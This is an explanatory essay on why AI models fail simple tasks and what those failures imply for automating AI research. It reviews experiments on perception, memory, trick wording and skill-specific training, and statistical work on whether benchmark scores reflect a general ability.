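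On a set called Mini-ARC, GPT-4o's score rose from 8% to 20% when it described the images first. On ACRE, a set of puzzles about which objects make a board light up, a weak model called LLaVA-1.5 solved 22% alone, 34.5% with its own descriptions, and 82.5% with GPT-4o's descriptions. GPT-4o alone solved 93%. LLaVA-1.5 could do most of the reasoning once it had a good description of the pictures.

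GPT-4o still failed about 80% of the Mini-ARC puzzles after describing them. Wang and colleagues attributed each failure to the first step that went wrong, so an error in perception could hide a later error in reasoning. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, descriptions reduced perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. Perception errors were the main cause of failure in these older models, but the models would have failed some of the puzzles they misread even if they had perceived them correctly.

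### Frozen weights and short memory

A model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, normally stay fixed after release. During a task the model can use its context, the text it can take in at once, but it doesn't keep learning as a person does. If a long project outgrows the context, software can replace the earlier part with a summary. The summary may leave out why the model made a choice, and the model may then undo its own good work.

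Making a task longer without making any step harder can help separate memory from reasoning. When Malek and colleagues asked GPT-4o to count six words at once in a longer paragraph, its success rate fell from 100% to 30%, while o1 still managed 95%. But o1 also did badly when it had enough to keep track of. It evaluated short logical formulas perfectly, but got only 35% right when the formulas had up to 12 layers, even though the rules of logic were the same. Guessing would have scored 25%. A small chance of error at every step would produce a similar decline, so the experiment doesn't show that memory alone caused it. Song and colleagues cite more direct evidence that old information interferes with recall of newer updates much more in models than in people.

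It is harder to test how much frozen weights limit a model, because that would require a comparable model that keeps learning. Some people expect such a model to overcome most of today's limits. Sceptics object that this expectation comes from imagining a forgetful person who gets their memory back. A person would make good use of a restored memory, but a model might lack other things that people need to learn from experience.

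Of these explanations, memory is also the least reassuring about research. A model can run an experiment without being able to see letters, but a research project may last months and depend on remembering why earlier attempts failed. Poor memory could hold back research automation as much as poor reasoning, even if the two are entirely separate.

### Trick wording

Models sometimes give the answer to a famous question when they are asked a different one. Malek and colleagues tested this by altering 97 well-known puzzles to make them trivial. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The chameleons can never all become the same colour. In the altered version, there are 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, so they can pair off and all turn maroon. The researchers then rewrote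 64 of the easy versions in new settings with the same logic, for example by replacing the chameleons with football fans.

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model did better on the reworded versions, so some of the failures happened because the questions resembled a famous puzzle, not because of their logic. But that resemblance doesn't explain many of the other failures. GPT-4o still missed nearly half of a set of questions whose answers were supposed to be obvious.

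*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on real riddles and on altered versions with no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. Nine models averaged 84.9% on real riddles and 50.7% on altered ones, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

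Fascendini and colleagues conclude that current models lack flexible reasoning, but their result about memorisation also fits a more limited explanation, in which a strong memory interferes with an ability the model has. The models also answered without extended reasoning, so the experiment can't show how they would do with time to think. Even without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to a literal reading for most of the altered riddles. People did badly on the original riddles, and nobody takes that as evidence that people can't do research.

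### Why human ease is a poor yardstick

Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception is harder for computers than reasoning, gives a reason to doubt that failures are damning just because the tasks are easy for us. The usual explanation is that our ancestors spent millions of years under evolutionary pressure to see and move well, so the brain does an enormous amount of this work without our noticing. Abstract reasoning is much more recent and takes conscious effort. A task can therefore feel easy to us because we evolved abilities that an AI model does not inherit.

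In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) compares multiplying ten-digit numbers with outlining the cats in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining objects until the 2010s. In a smaller example, Wang and colleagues point out that people find ARC-AGI puzzles much harder when the coloured grids become rows of numbers, although the rule is the same.

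Tasks that are easy for people are not always hard for machines. If they were, we could tell which AI abilities might come next by looking at how hard each one is for people, as AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* notes. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* argues that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines don't match very well, but aren't opposites. People remember the striking mismatches and forget the many tasks that are easy for both.

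Within one kind of work, human difficulty can still help predict AI difficulty. Models fail more often at software tasks that take people longer, and METR's time horizons depend on this pattern. Human difficulty is least reliable for comparing very different tasks, such as counting letters and debugging a training run. This also weakens some optimistic arguments. If a child's success at a puzzle is a poor guide to how hard the puzzle is for AI, then a theorem's difficulty for mathematicians is also a poor guide to how close AI is to doing other kinds of research.

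### Measuring research and listing the gaps

Forecasters can start with a test of research work and ask what it leaves out, instead of inferring research ability from unrelated tasks. This is the "benchmarks plus gaps" argument.

1. Define the endpoint. For example, AI makes progress in algorithms five times as fast as it would be without newer AI. Almost fully automated research engineering, together with the research judgement of a typical researcher at a leading company, might be enough.
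2. Choose a benchmark close to the work, such as RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and extrapolate when AI will reach the top of it.
3. List the gaps between a top score and the endpoint. Real projects take longer, give worse feedback and involve much larger codebases, and AI must also become cheaper or faster than people. Leave room for gaps that nobody has thought of.
4. Estimate how long each gap will take to close at the recent pace of progress, then adjust for changes in computing power and for AI's own help with the research.

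The total time depends on whether developers can close the gaps in parallel. If three gaps would take 6, 12 and 18 months, closing them all would take 18 months in parallel, or 36 months if each had to wait for the one before.

In this argument, a simple failure changes the forecast only if someone can say which part of a researcher's job it would prevent. Miscounting letters almost certainly doesn't matter, because a model can write a program to count them. Losing track of a long task is relevant because it is part of the gap between short projects and long ones.

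Critics of the argument doubt step 4. Once someone can measure a gap well, it becomes another benchmark that companies can train for. The remaining gaps are the hardest to measure, and they will probably close more slowly than past benchmark scores suggest. Others add that RE-Bench doesn't test whether AI can invent new concepts, which may be the most important gap. A defender can reply that cheap, fast experiments would help people find new concepts too.

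These criticisms suggest that simple failures may be useful clues. If nobody can say exactly what a model lacks, an absurd mistake may help identify it.

### Can separate explanations excuse any failure?

The main objection to the local view is that someone determined to believe in a model's ability can use it to explain away any failure. They can blame miscounted letters on tokens, a failed visual puzzle on perception, and a failed riddle on its wording. Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar criticism of people who dismiss every success as "just predicting the next token". These people apply the explanation afterwards, and it gives them no way to predict what a model will be able to do next.

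The reply is that an explanation is more than an excuse if it can be tested, and a good one must predict which variants of a task a model will get right. Accurate descriptions helped, as expected if poor perception is to blame. But lists with more tokens weren't harder to count, which is evidence against blaming the number of tokens.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, put the best-known version of the repair-shop question through a test like this. It asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The common explanation, which *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls "salience bias", is that the short distance attracts so much weight that the model overlooks the need to bring the car. Li and colleagues measured each model's preference at distance d as

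s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

which is positive when the model prefers walking. A model that properly took the car into account would have a negative score at every distance. In all seven open models they tested, the score instead fell with distance along nearly the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop:

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ,

where δ is a roughly constant negative shift. The need for the car made driving more likely, but distance still had a large influence. Six of the seven models preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh chose driving throughout, but only because it had little preference for walking even to a nearby coffee shop.

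The salience explanation correctly predicts that models do better as the distance grows. But it only partly excuses their failure, because it implies that they give an essential condition too little weight. It also casts doubt on an apparent fix. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that instructions to state the goal before answering raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the question from 0% to 85%. The model may have had the ability all along, or the instructions may have made it favour driving in general, even when someone only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash.

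To tell these apart, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit. One pair changes a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. They defined selectivity as the rate at which a model chooses the more cautious action when the hidden condition applies, minus the rate when it doesn't. Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the cautious action when the condition applied, but also chose it 18% of the time when it didn't, for a selectivity of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 and the human raters 0.87. The researchers then tried three kinds of instruction on four models, including one that broke the goal into steps, much as Jo's did. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. They didn't test Jo's exact instructions, but a higher score on the original question is not enough to show that a model has understood it.

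The strongest remaining objection to this view is that several failures may share one cause. In the altered riddles, the trivial puzzles and the car-wash question, a familiar cue suggests an answer that the rest of the question should rule out. Song and colleagues call the ability to resist such answers inhibitory control and judge it weak in language models. A single weakness is a simpler explanation than three unrelated quirks, and it could matter in research, where a result that looks familiar may have an unusual cause. But researchers can measure this weakness, and it varies between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.88 on Li and colleagues' pairs, about the same as the human participants.

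## The view that AI skills are trained one by one

Differences between models on simple tasks may largely reflect which skills their developers chose to train. On this view, AI companies improve many skills at once because customers want all of them, so scores on different benchmarks rise together even if no single ability explains them. A model fails a simple task because nobody trained it in that skill. We can't infer much about its research ability from the failure, because that depends on whether its developer trained it to do research.

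Jay Kruer gives a similar account of where models' skills come from and concludes that AI will need human supervision in most fields. That conclusion may not follow even if the account is right. If companies keep paying to train one skill after another, those skills may eventually cover most of what a researcher does.

### Deep and contingent worlds

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two worlds we might be living in. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only increase that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to do completely unrelated work to improve each one.

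AI has resembled each of these worlds at different times. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Later, language models trained to predict the next word of web text overtook specialised programs at one language task after another.

Benchmark scores look much the same whether AI skills are trained one by one or come from a general ability. Suppose that coding and mathematics have nothing in common, and that a company spends $10 million on training each in the first year, $20 million in the second and $40 million in the third. If every doubling adds 20 percentage points, three successive models might score 30%, 50% and 70% on both. The correlation between the two sets of scores would be 1, and a factor analysis would find a single general factor that reflected only the company's budget.

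If the company stopped spending on mathematics, its models would keep improving at mathematics in the deep world, because of the work on coding, but would stall in the contingent one. Burnham counts a second, weaker pattern in the benchmark data as only a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the Claude models in the data did well at agentic tasks but were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. This pattern is barely distinguishable from noise.

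Burnham thinks the large sums that companies spend on specialised training data are stronger evidence. But companies could be buying this data even if what a model learns from it carries over very well to other tasks.

Burnham proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data, then checking whether its scores correlate with general capability. In the deep world, models that lead on other benchmarks should also lead on this one. In the contingent world, most of their lead should disappear, because nobody has trained them for that skill.

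Outsiders can't see what a model learned from, so it is hard for them to tell which tasks are unusual for it. *Let's teach an LLM to play a game* (2026) notes that many supposedly unseen test tasks are similar enough to training data for a model to rely on the resemblance. Burnham also suspects a selection effect, since benchmarks on which the top models do badly attract the most attention. If people mainly hear about the unusual tests that good models fail, they will underestimate how much general capability predicts.

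### How checkable rewards create peaks

Much of the recent training that gives models specialised skills is reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely. For a programming task, the score can come from running the program's tests. If 3 of 16 attempts pass, the model becomes more likely to do what those three did and the others didn't. For tasks that require judgement, experts would have to grade every attempt, which is slow and expensive.

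In a November 2025 post that Simon Willison quotes in *43 posts tagged "andrej-karpathy"*, Karpathy says that to practise a task, a model must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each one. Mathematics and programming meet all three conditions, but running a company doesn't, because nobody can restart a company thousands of times from the same point.

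Even when a skill is easy to check, someone has to want AI to have it. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, attributes jaggedness to some combination of whether a skill is "verifiable" and whether "labs care". His example is chess, at which GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5. He credits the improvement to a large amount of chess data that OpenAI had added to the training set, though some people took it as a sign of general progress.

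He also says that the companies have "patched" the failure to count the letters in "strawberry". In the contingent world, famous failures should disappear this way, when someone notices one and a company trains it away without making the model better at much else. In November 2026, Mollick wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the unevenness of Anthropic's newest model was no longer about simple errors. A long series of patches could explain that, but so could a general ability that has grown enough to cover the easy cases.

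SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* gives an idea of how much companies have gained from this kind of training. OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. So 18 months of improvement came from what OpenAI did after the initial training on text, including much more reinforcement learning. This is the stage at which a company chooses what its model practises, though practice at the chosen tasks may also have improved the model at others.

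Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a way to express that possibility mathematically. Let Cᵢ be a model's performance at skill i, and let ∇Cᵢ be the direction in which to change the model's parameters to improve that skill fastest. The overlap between skills i and j is the cosine of the angle between their two directions:

κᵢⱼ = (∇Cᵢ · ∇Cⱼ) / (‖∇Cᵢ‖ ‖∇Cⱼ‖).

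A small training step that improves skill j changes skill i in proportion to κᵢⱼ. If κ is 1, training either skill improves both. If it is 0, training one has no effect on the other, and if it is negative, training one makes the other worse. For most pairs of skills, κ would be close to 1 in the deep world and close to 0 in the contingent world.

Shu and Wei argue that a fixed amount of training forces a trade-off between skills unless they overlap. Their paper is purely theoretical and includes no measurements of real models. Uneven training also doesn't necessarily produce uneven skills, since some skills may take less training to learn than others.

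### A puzzle solver that fails the easiest puzzles

Outsiders can't observe how a commercial model becomes especially good at a task, but they can train a small model and control all its training data. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, did this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

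Bhatia wrote each solution as a sentence. The first 16 symbols give the starting board, each later symbol gives the next tile to move, and a full stop marks the end. An ordinary algorithm solved a million random boards, and Bhatia trained a GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT, to continue these sentences. The training data contained only puzzle solutions and no human language.

The model made exactly the same moves as the algorithm on 2,996 of 3,000 new boards. It solved two of the remaining four by another route and failed the other two. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has over ten trillion solvable arrangements and the training set covered only about one in ten million of them.

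Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from being solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It did the same with a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. In both cases, it gave its first wrong move a probability of over 97%.

This happened because Bhatia chose the training boards at random. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so a set of a million will usually contain none. Every training solution ended with the move that completes the puzzle, so the training data included that move a million times, but only after a long series of other moves. The model couldn't make the same move at the start of a game.

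This experiment is a clear counterexample to the idea that anything able to solve hard problems must be able to solve easy ones. The model's skill was general across well-scrambled boards but did not extend beyond the kinds of boards in its training data. Chatbots learn from far more varied data, so although the experiment shows how a gap can arise, it doesn't show how many gaps a chatbot has or whether any of them affects an important part of research.

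Small models may also learn the parts of a task in an order that would seem strange in a person. People add long numbers starting with the units because they need to know what to carry. In *Shattered compositionality* (2026), small models learned the thousands digit first, even when they had to write the units digit first.

### Gaps that more data does not fill

The 15-puzzle model failed because easy boards were missing from its training data. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) used a task with a known correct answer for every input and found gaps with other causes.

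In each round, a small network sees four masses, each placed in one of five slots. Only the total in slot 1 matters. The board is low if that total is at most 1, high if it is at least 2, and neutral in between. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it as it was. The network must predict the category of the next board:

| Switch | Low | Neutral | High |
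|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| On | 25% | 25% | 50% |

To do this well, the network has to classify slot 1 correctly and remember the position of the switch. Tsiokos trained networks on the predictions alone and then checked whether a simple classifier could read the slot totals from their internal activity. After training, the classifier recovered the slot 1 total on 97–98% of new boards. For the four irrelevant slots, its success rate fell from 24–37% before training to 5–10% afterwards. In another version of the task, which required all five totals, it recovered each of them on 88–95% of boards. Training seems to have shaped the networks' internal activity to fit what each task required, although the two versions differed in other ways too, and the networks may still contain the irrelevant totals in a form that is harder to read.

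The networks' average error was tiny, but in the worst test sequences their predictions were as far off as they would be with the wrong switch position. The boards they misclassified tended to have a slot 1 total close to a cutoff. In one set of three networks, 433 of the 473 misclassified boards were in narrow bands around the cutoffs.

Adding more of these borderline boards to the training data did not consistently help. Some networks had also learned to output the slot totals, but their predictions did not use that output. When Tsiokos connected the two, without adding any data, the number of misclassified boards fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17. A network can therefore compute information that a task needs and still not use it for that task.

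Networks could also lose a skill through further training. Tsiokos took three networks that calculated the total correctly for all 1,555 possible sequences of masses in a slot and trained them further on predictions alone. After one training step, they got 393, 5 and 518 of the sequences right. With a learning rate a tenth as large, each still got at least 1,468 right.

These results support the idea that models learn what their training rewards, but they also suggest that failing a simple task doesn't always mean the skill was never trained. A developer may have trained the skill and then damaged it while training something else, or the model may have the skill but not apply it. The networks had only about 40,000 parameters, and Tsiokos leaves open whether large models behave the same way.

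### How gaps look to a user

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, looks at the same unevenness as an economist and asks what it means for someone who can't see where the gaps are. Imagine all possible tasks spread along a line. The model knows the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. For a task x between two known points a and b, the expected squared error is

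error(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

The error is zero at each known point and greatest halfway between two neighboring ones. This maximum is 0.5 for a gap of length 2 and rises to 2 for a gap of length 8.

If gaps of 2 and 8 alternate, the average gap is 5. But 80% of tasks fall in the long gaps, because those take up 80% of the line, so the gap around a task averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8. If the known points fall at random, the gap around a task is on average twice as long as the average gap. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox, and it means that users encounter a model's weak spots more often than a count of its gaps would suggest.

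Gans treats scaling up a model as adding known points. Doubling the density of these points shrinks the gaps to 1 and 4 and halves the error, but 80% of tasks still fall in the long gaps. So models can keep improving on average while staying just as uneven in relative terms. Their reliability can also vary between tasks that look almost the same. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) found this with variations of simple problems.

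A user who knows where a model's gaps are can rely on it where it is accurate and do the other tasks themselves, so even a model too unreliable to use blindly becomes worth having. An AI company that knew which experiments its agents handled badly could automate the rest.

Gans's model assumes some of what a defender of the contingent view needs to prove. It assumes that the right answers vary so irregularly from task to task that an AI can only estimate them from the nearest answers it knows. But when a subject follows a rule, an AI that learns the rule can handle an enormous number of cases at once, as happened with the 15 puzzle's well-scrambled boards. The constant unevenness in Gans's model also depends on new knowledge arriving at random. A company that looked for the widest gaps in its AI's knowledge and trained on those would make the AI's abilities more even, and Gans treats this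 as a separate investment from scaling.

### Which parts of research a model can practise

If developers have to train skills separately, AI should improve fastest at research work that a computer can check, such as making training code run faster or finding settings that reduce a model's error. Karpathy built autoresearch, in which a coding agent runs hundreds of experiments on how to train a small language model. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a variant on the company's template software. According to Willison, about 120 automated experiments made the software 53% faster, and its 974 existing tests showed whether a change had broken anything.

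Judgement tasks should improve more slowly. Karpathy complains that models write bloated, awkward code, and says they failed when he asked them to simplify an already minimal program for training a language model. He suspects that taste isn't improving because reinforcement learning doesn't reward it, though he sees no fundamental obstacle. Training on checkable work should also do little to improve judgement. A model that gets much better at speeding up code would be no better at deciding which experiment is worth running.

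But companies can make more kinds of work checkable. Karpathy thinks almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, for example by having a panel of models grade a piece of writing. In AI research, experiments can supply the grades. A company could train a model to pick the better of two research ideas, as in the experiment Chan and colleagues describe. It would test both ideas and reward the model for correct predictions.

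The cost would depend on the size of the experiments. Ten thousand comparisons would cost $20,000 at $2 each, but $10 billion if each needed a $1 million training run. Judgement about small experiments could therefore improve long before judgement about large ones, unless what is learned from small experiments also applies to large ones.

The contingent view doesn't imply that research automation will be slow. Burnham doubts there is any limit in principle to how many things developers can train a model to do, and expects capabilities to keep improving quite generally as long as growth and investment continue. If the contingent view is right, though, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". AI companies have an obvious reason to pay for research skills, because they would be the first to use them.

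### Whether practice at many tasks becomes general skill

People who favour the deep view can accept that companies train models on thousands of separate tasks and still expect the models to develop a general ability. A model has a limited number of parameters, and one method that works for a thousand tasks uses fewer of them than a thousand separate tricks. The more varied the training, the more a model gains from learning such methods.

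According to Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review*, models rewarded for correct answers to mathematics and programming puzzles developed general strategies without being shown them, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps and going back when an approach failed. Both strategies are useful for working out why an experiment went wrong. But the essay also describes abilities that "spike" near subjects where answers can be checked, so the strategies evidently did not carry over equally well to everything.

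The experiments on small models can't settle whether AI skills are trained one by one. Bhatia trained a model on one puzzle and Tsiokos trained networks on variants of one game, so neither kind of training did much to encourage broader skills. If general skill comes from training on varied tasks, experiments like these would not show it.

The market for practice environments doesn't settle whether AI skills are trained one by one, either. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* treats that market as a sign that models don't learn as people do. But people with plenty of general ability also train for years to enter a profession, so companies might buy practice environments whether or not models learn as people do. The amount of practice each new skill takes would be a better indication. A model is learning office programs separately if it needs as much training on the tenth as on the first, but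 if it needs only a tenth as much, the earlier training has taught it something general.

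## Do AI abilities rise and fall together?

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. This may come from a general ability or from companies training many skills at once. In either case, the stronger the correlation between benchmarks, the more a test of simple tasks can help identify which model is better at research.

Researchers have measured correlations between AI abilities many times since 2023, and nearly all are positive. But they are easy to overestimate, because newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything.

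### The first factor analyses

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed how 29 models scored on 27 tasks, including summarising news articles, solving arithmetic problems and predicting the next words of a text. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors gave the best balance of accuracy and simplicity, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning. Together they accounted for 82% of the variance, but none accounted for more than 33%.

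Twenty-nine models is a very small sample for 27 tasks, and the three factors reproduced the correlations poorly. They scored 0.70 on a common index of fit that runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.9. A second technique, better suited to small samples, produced a similar grouping, but it used the same 29 models.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used far more data. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models whose results were listed on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. After removing near-copies, they kept 591 models with scores on 12 tests. Every correlation between tests was positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They report that in people, the average correlation is typically 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor typically accounts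 for 40–50% of the variance.

Part of this difference comes from greater measurement error in human scores, because people get tired and distracted, while a model can answer thousands of questions. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at their six shortest tests, with at most 52 questions each, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure.

They found only one narrower factor beneath the general factor, and it combined subject knowledge with reading and writing. They had expected four separate factors for reasoning, mathematical knowledge, subject knowledge, and reading and writing.

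In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used a related method, principal component analysis. It combines all the scores into a weighted sum, the first principal component, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variance as possible. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variance, and so on. Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that, with 77 models and seven benchmarks, the first component explained about 80% of the variance and the first three together explained 97%. Ruan and colleagues used the components to predict how models would do on more complex tasks, including some where progress had seemed to jump unpredictably.

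The 80% is not directly comparable with Ilić and Gignac's 66%. Factor analysis sets aside variance that is peculiar to one test, such as the effect of an unusual answer format, and principal component analysis does not. The number of tests matters too. If every pair among p tests has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is

share = (1 + (p − 1)r) / p.

Even if tests were unrelated, the first component would explain 25% of the variation in scores with four tests and 8% with 12. A large first component is therefore weaker evidence that abilities rise and fall together when it comes from only a few tests.

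### Agreement between newer benchmarks

Epoch AI has compared newer benchmarks using rank correlation, which measures how similarly two tests rank models, regardless of the gaps between scores. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

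Correlations between categories (0.68) are only slightly lower than those within them (0.79), so a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. If mathematics and coding were separate skills and nothing else made them improve together, the gap would be much larger.

Some of these correlations are based on very little data, since a pair of benchmarks can have as few as five models in common. If two tests ranked five models at random, the correlation would be 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. Epoch AI also warns that the range of release dates affects the results. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Two tests that cover only a year of models could more easily rank them differently.

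In a separate principal component analysis, Epoch AI found that the first component captured about half the variance in its benchmark data. The main weights were all positive and fairly similar, including the weight on SimpleBench, a set of everyday trick questions. Many scores were missing, so Epoch AI filled each gap using scores from the five most similar models. This assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on others, which may have made the general pattern look stronger than it is.

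The second component is Burnham's faint pattern of Claude models doing well at agentic tasks but less well at advanced mathematics. It also had negative weights on video and images. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. If the component is real, models from different companies still differ after accounting for each model's general ability level.

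### How a shared trend creates a correlation

Suppose that skill at chess and skill at translating Welsh are unrelated, and that four new models come out every year. Of each year's four, one is good at both, one only at chess, one only at translation, and one at neither. The average score on each skill rises by 20 points a year. Each cell below gives a model's chess score, then its translation score.

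| Year | Good at both | Good at chess | Good at translation | Good at neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25, 25 | 25, 15 | 15, 25 | 15, 15 |
| 2 | 45, 45 | 45, 35 | 35, 45 | 35, 35 |
| 3 | 65, 65 | 65, 55 | 55, 65 | 55, 55 |

Within any one year, the correlation between chess and translation is zero. Across all 12 models, Σxy is 3,200 and Σx² and Σy² are both 3,500, so the correlation is 3,200/3,500, or 0.91. Someone who ignored the years would conclude that chess ability explains 84% of the variance in translation.

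Date adjustment removes this effect. In the example, subtracting each year's average leaves every score at +5 or −5, and the correlation returns to zero. With real data, researchers usually fit a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and then analyse how far each model lies above or below the line. If release date explains the same share of the variance, R², in two tests that both improve over time, the adjusted correlation is

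adjusted r = (r − R²) / (1 − R²).

In the example, r and R² are both 0.91, so the adjusted correlation is zero. If the two skills had correlated at 0.95 instead, it would have been 0.42. A high raw correlation can therefore fall to zero or to a moderate value, depending on how much of it the trend explains. The same calculation works for model size.

### Why AI models are an awkward sample

Psychologists who study intelligence usually test people who are independent of one another and weren't designed to outscore the previous generation. AI models differ in both respects. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) points out that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so later models are better than early ones at everything.

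Differences in size have a similar effect. The largest model in Burnell and colleagues' sample had about 1,300 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the correlation between comprehension and the logarithm of model size was 0.70.

Many models are also closely related. Of those 29 models, 17 came from OpenAI or Cohere. They included four sizes of GPT-3, as well as versions of each that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. When otherwise similar models differ in size, the bigger ones do better on most tests, which creates correlations in the same way as the series of years in the example.

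Near-copies of the same size make a sample look larger than it is, so the results seem more certain, but they don't necessarily strengthen the general factor. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results from 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, using progressively looser definitions of a distinct model.

Companies also train their models toward the same well-known benchmarks and on much of the same internet text. Krakauer notes that both practices could make abilities correlate without any shared mechanism inside the models, as in the "contingent" world, where skills are trained separately.

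Selection could instead lower the correlations between models' scores. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that do well in internal testing. The released models would then differ less from one another, which often lowers correlations.

Finally, the tests can be too similar. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests used questions from one benchmark, MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams. Their three tests of subject knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were close to being the same test. In an extreme case, nine copies of one test and three unrelated tests would give a first component of 75% even if no general ability existed. The real tests were more varied, but Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the similarity between tests may have inflated the general factor. Their tests also included no spatial puzzles, which are often part of human intelligence tests.

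### Adjusting for size and date

Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark with tasks such as evaluating logical expressions, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between scores on different sets was 0.64. After Kearns adjusted for model size by removing the part of each score that the number of parameters predicted, the average fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of sets became slightly negatively correlated. The largest component's share of the variance fell from roughly 62% to 49%.

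Model size predicted scores on some tests much better than on others. It explained 52% of the variance in scores on a task about humorous changes to names, but only 12% on a task about working out who is telling the truth. Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale, because a small model trained on much more text can beat a larger one, so some of the remaining correlation may reflect differences in how much computing power went into each model.

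Kearns reports that the largest factor in an ordinary factor analysis accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests share. In Kearns's own statistical model, which adjusts for size and transforms the scores to allow for their S-shaped relationship with size, the largest factor accounted for only 41%. The figure was also 41% with the transformation and no adjustment for size. How researchers express the scores can therefore greatly affect how dominant a factor looks.

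Krakauer adjusted for release date instead, using 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. Removing this trend reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71, so most of the pattern did not depend on newer models being better.

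Krakauer also compared models from different periods, using four of the same benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the general factor was strongest when companies were all scaling up similar models, and that it weakened once some of them began training models to reason at length before answering. This may be right, but the 64% is based on only four models. If four models had unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average. Leading models were also close to full marks on some of these benchmarks, which leaves only small differences between them. When Krakauer analysed the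 newer and older models together, the first component still accounted for 93% of the variance.

Another of Krakauer's results is weaker evidence of specialisation than it looks. After the first component was removed from the scores on the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. But removing a component that weights all the tests about equally makes each model's leftover scores add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its usual level on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

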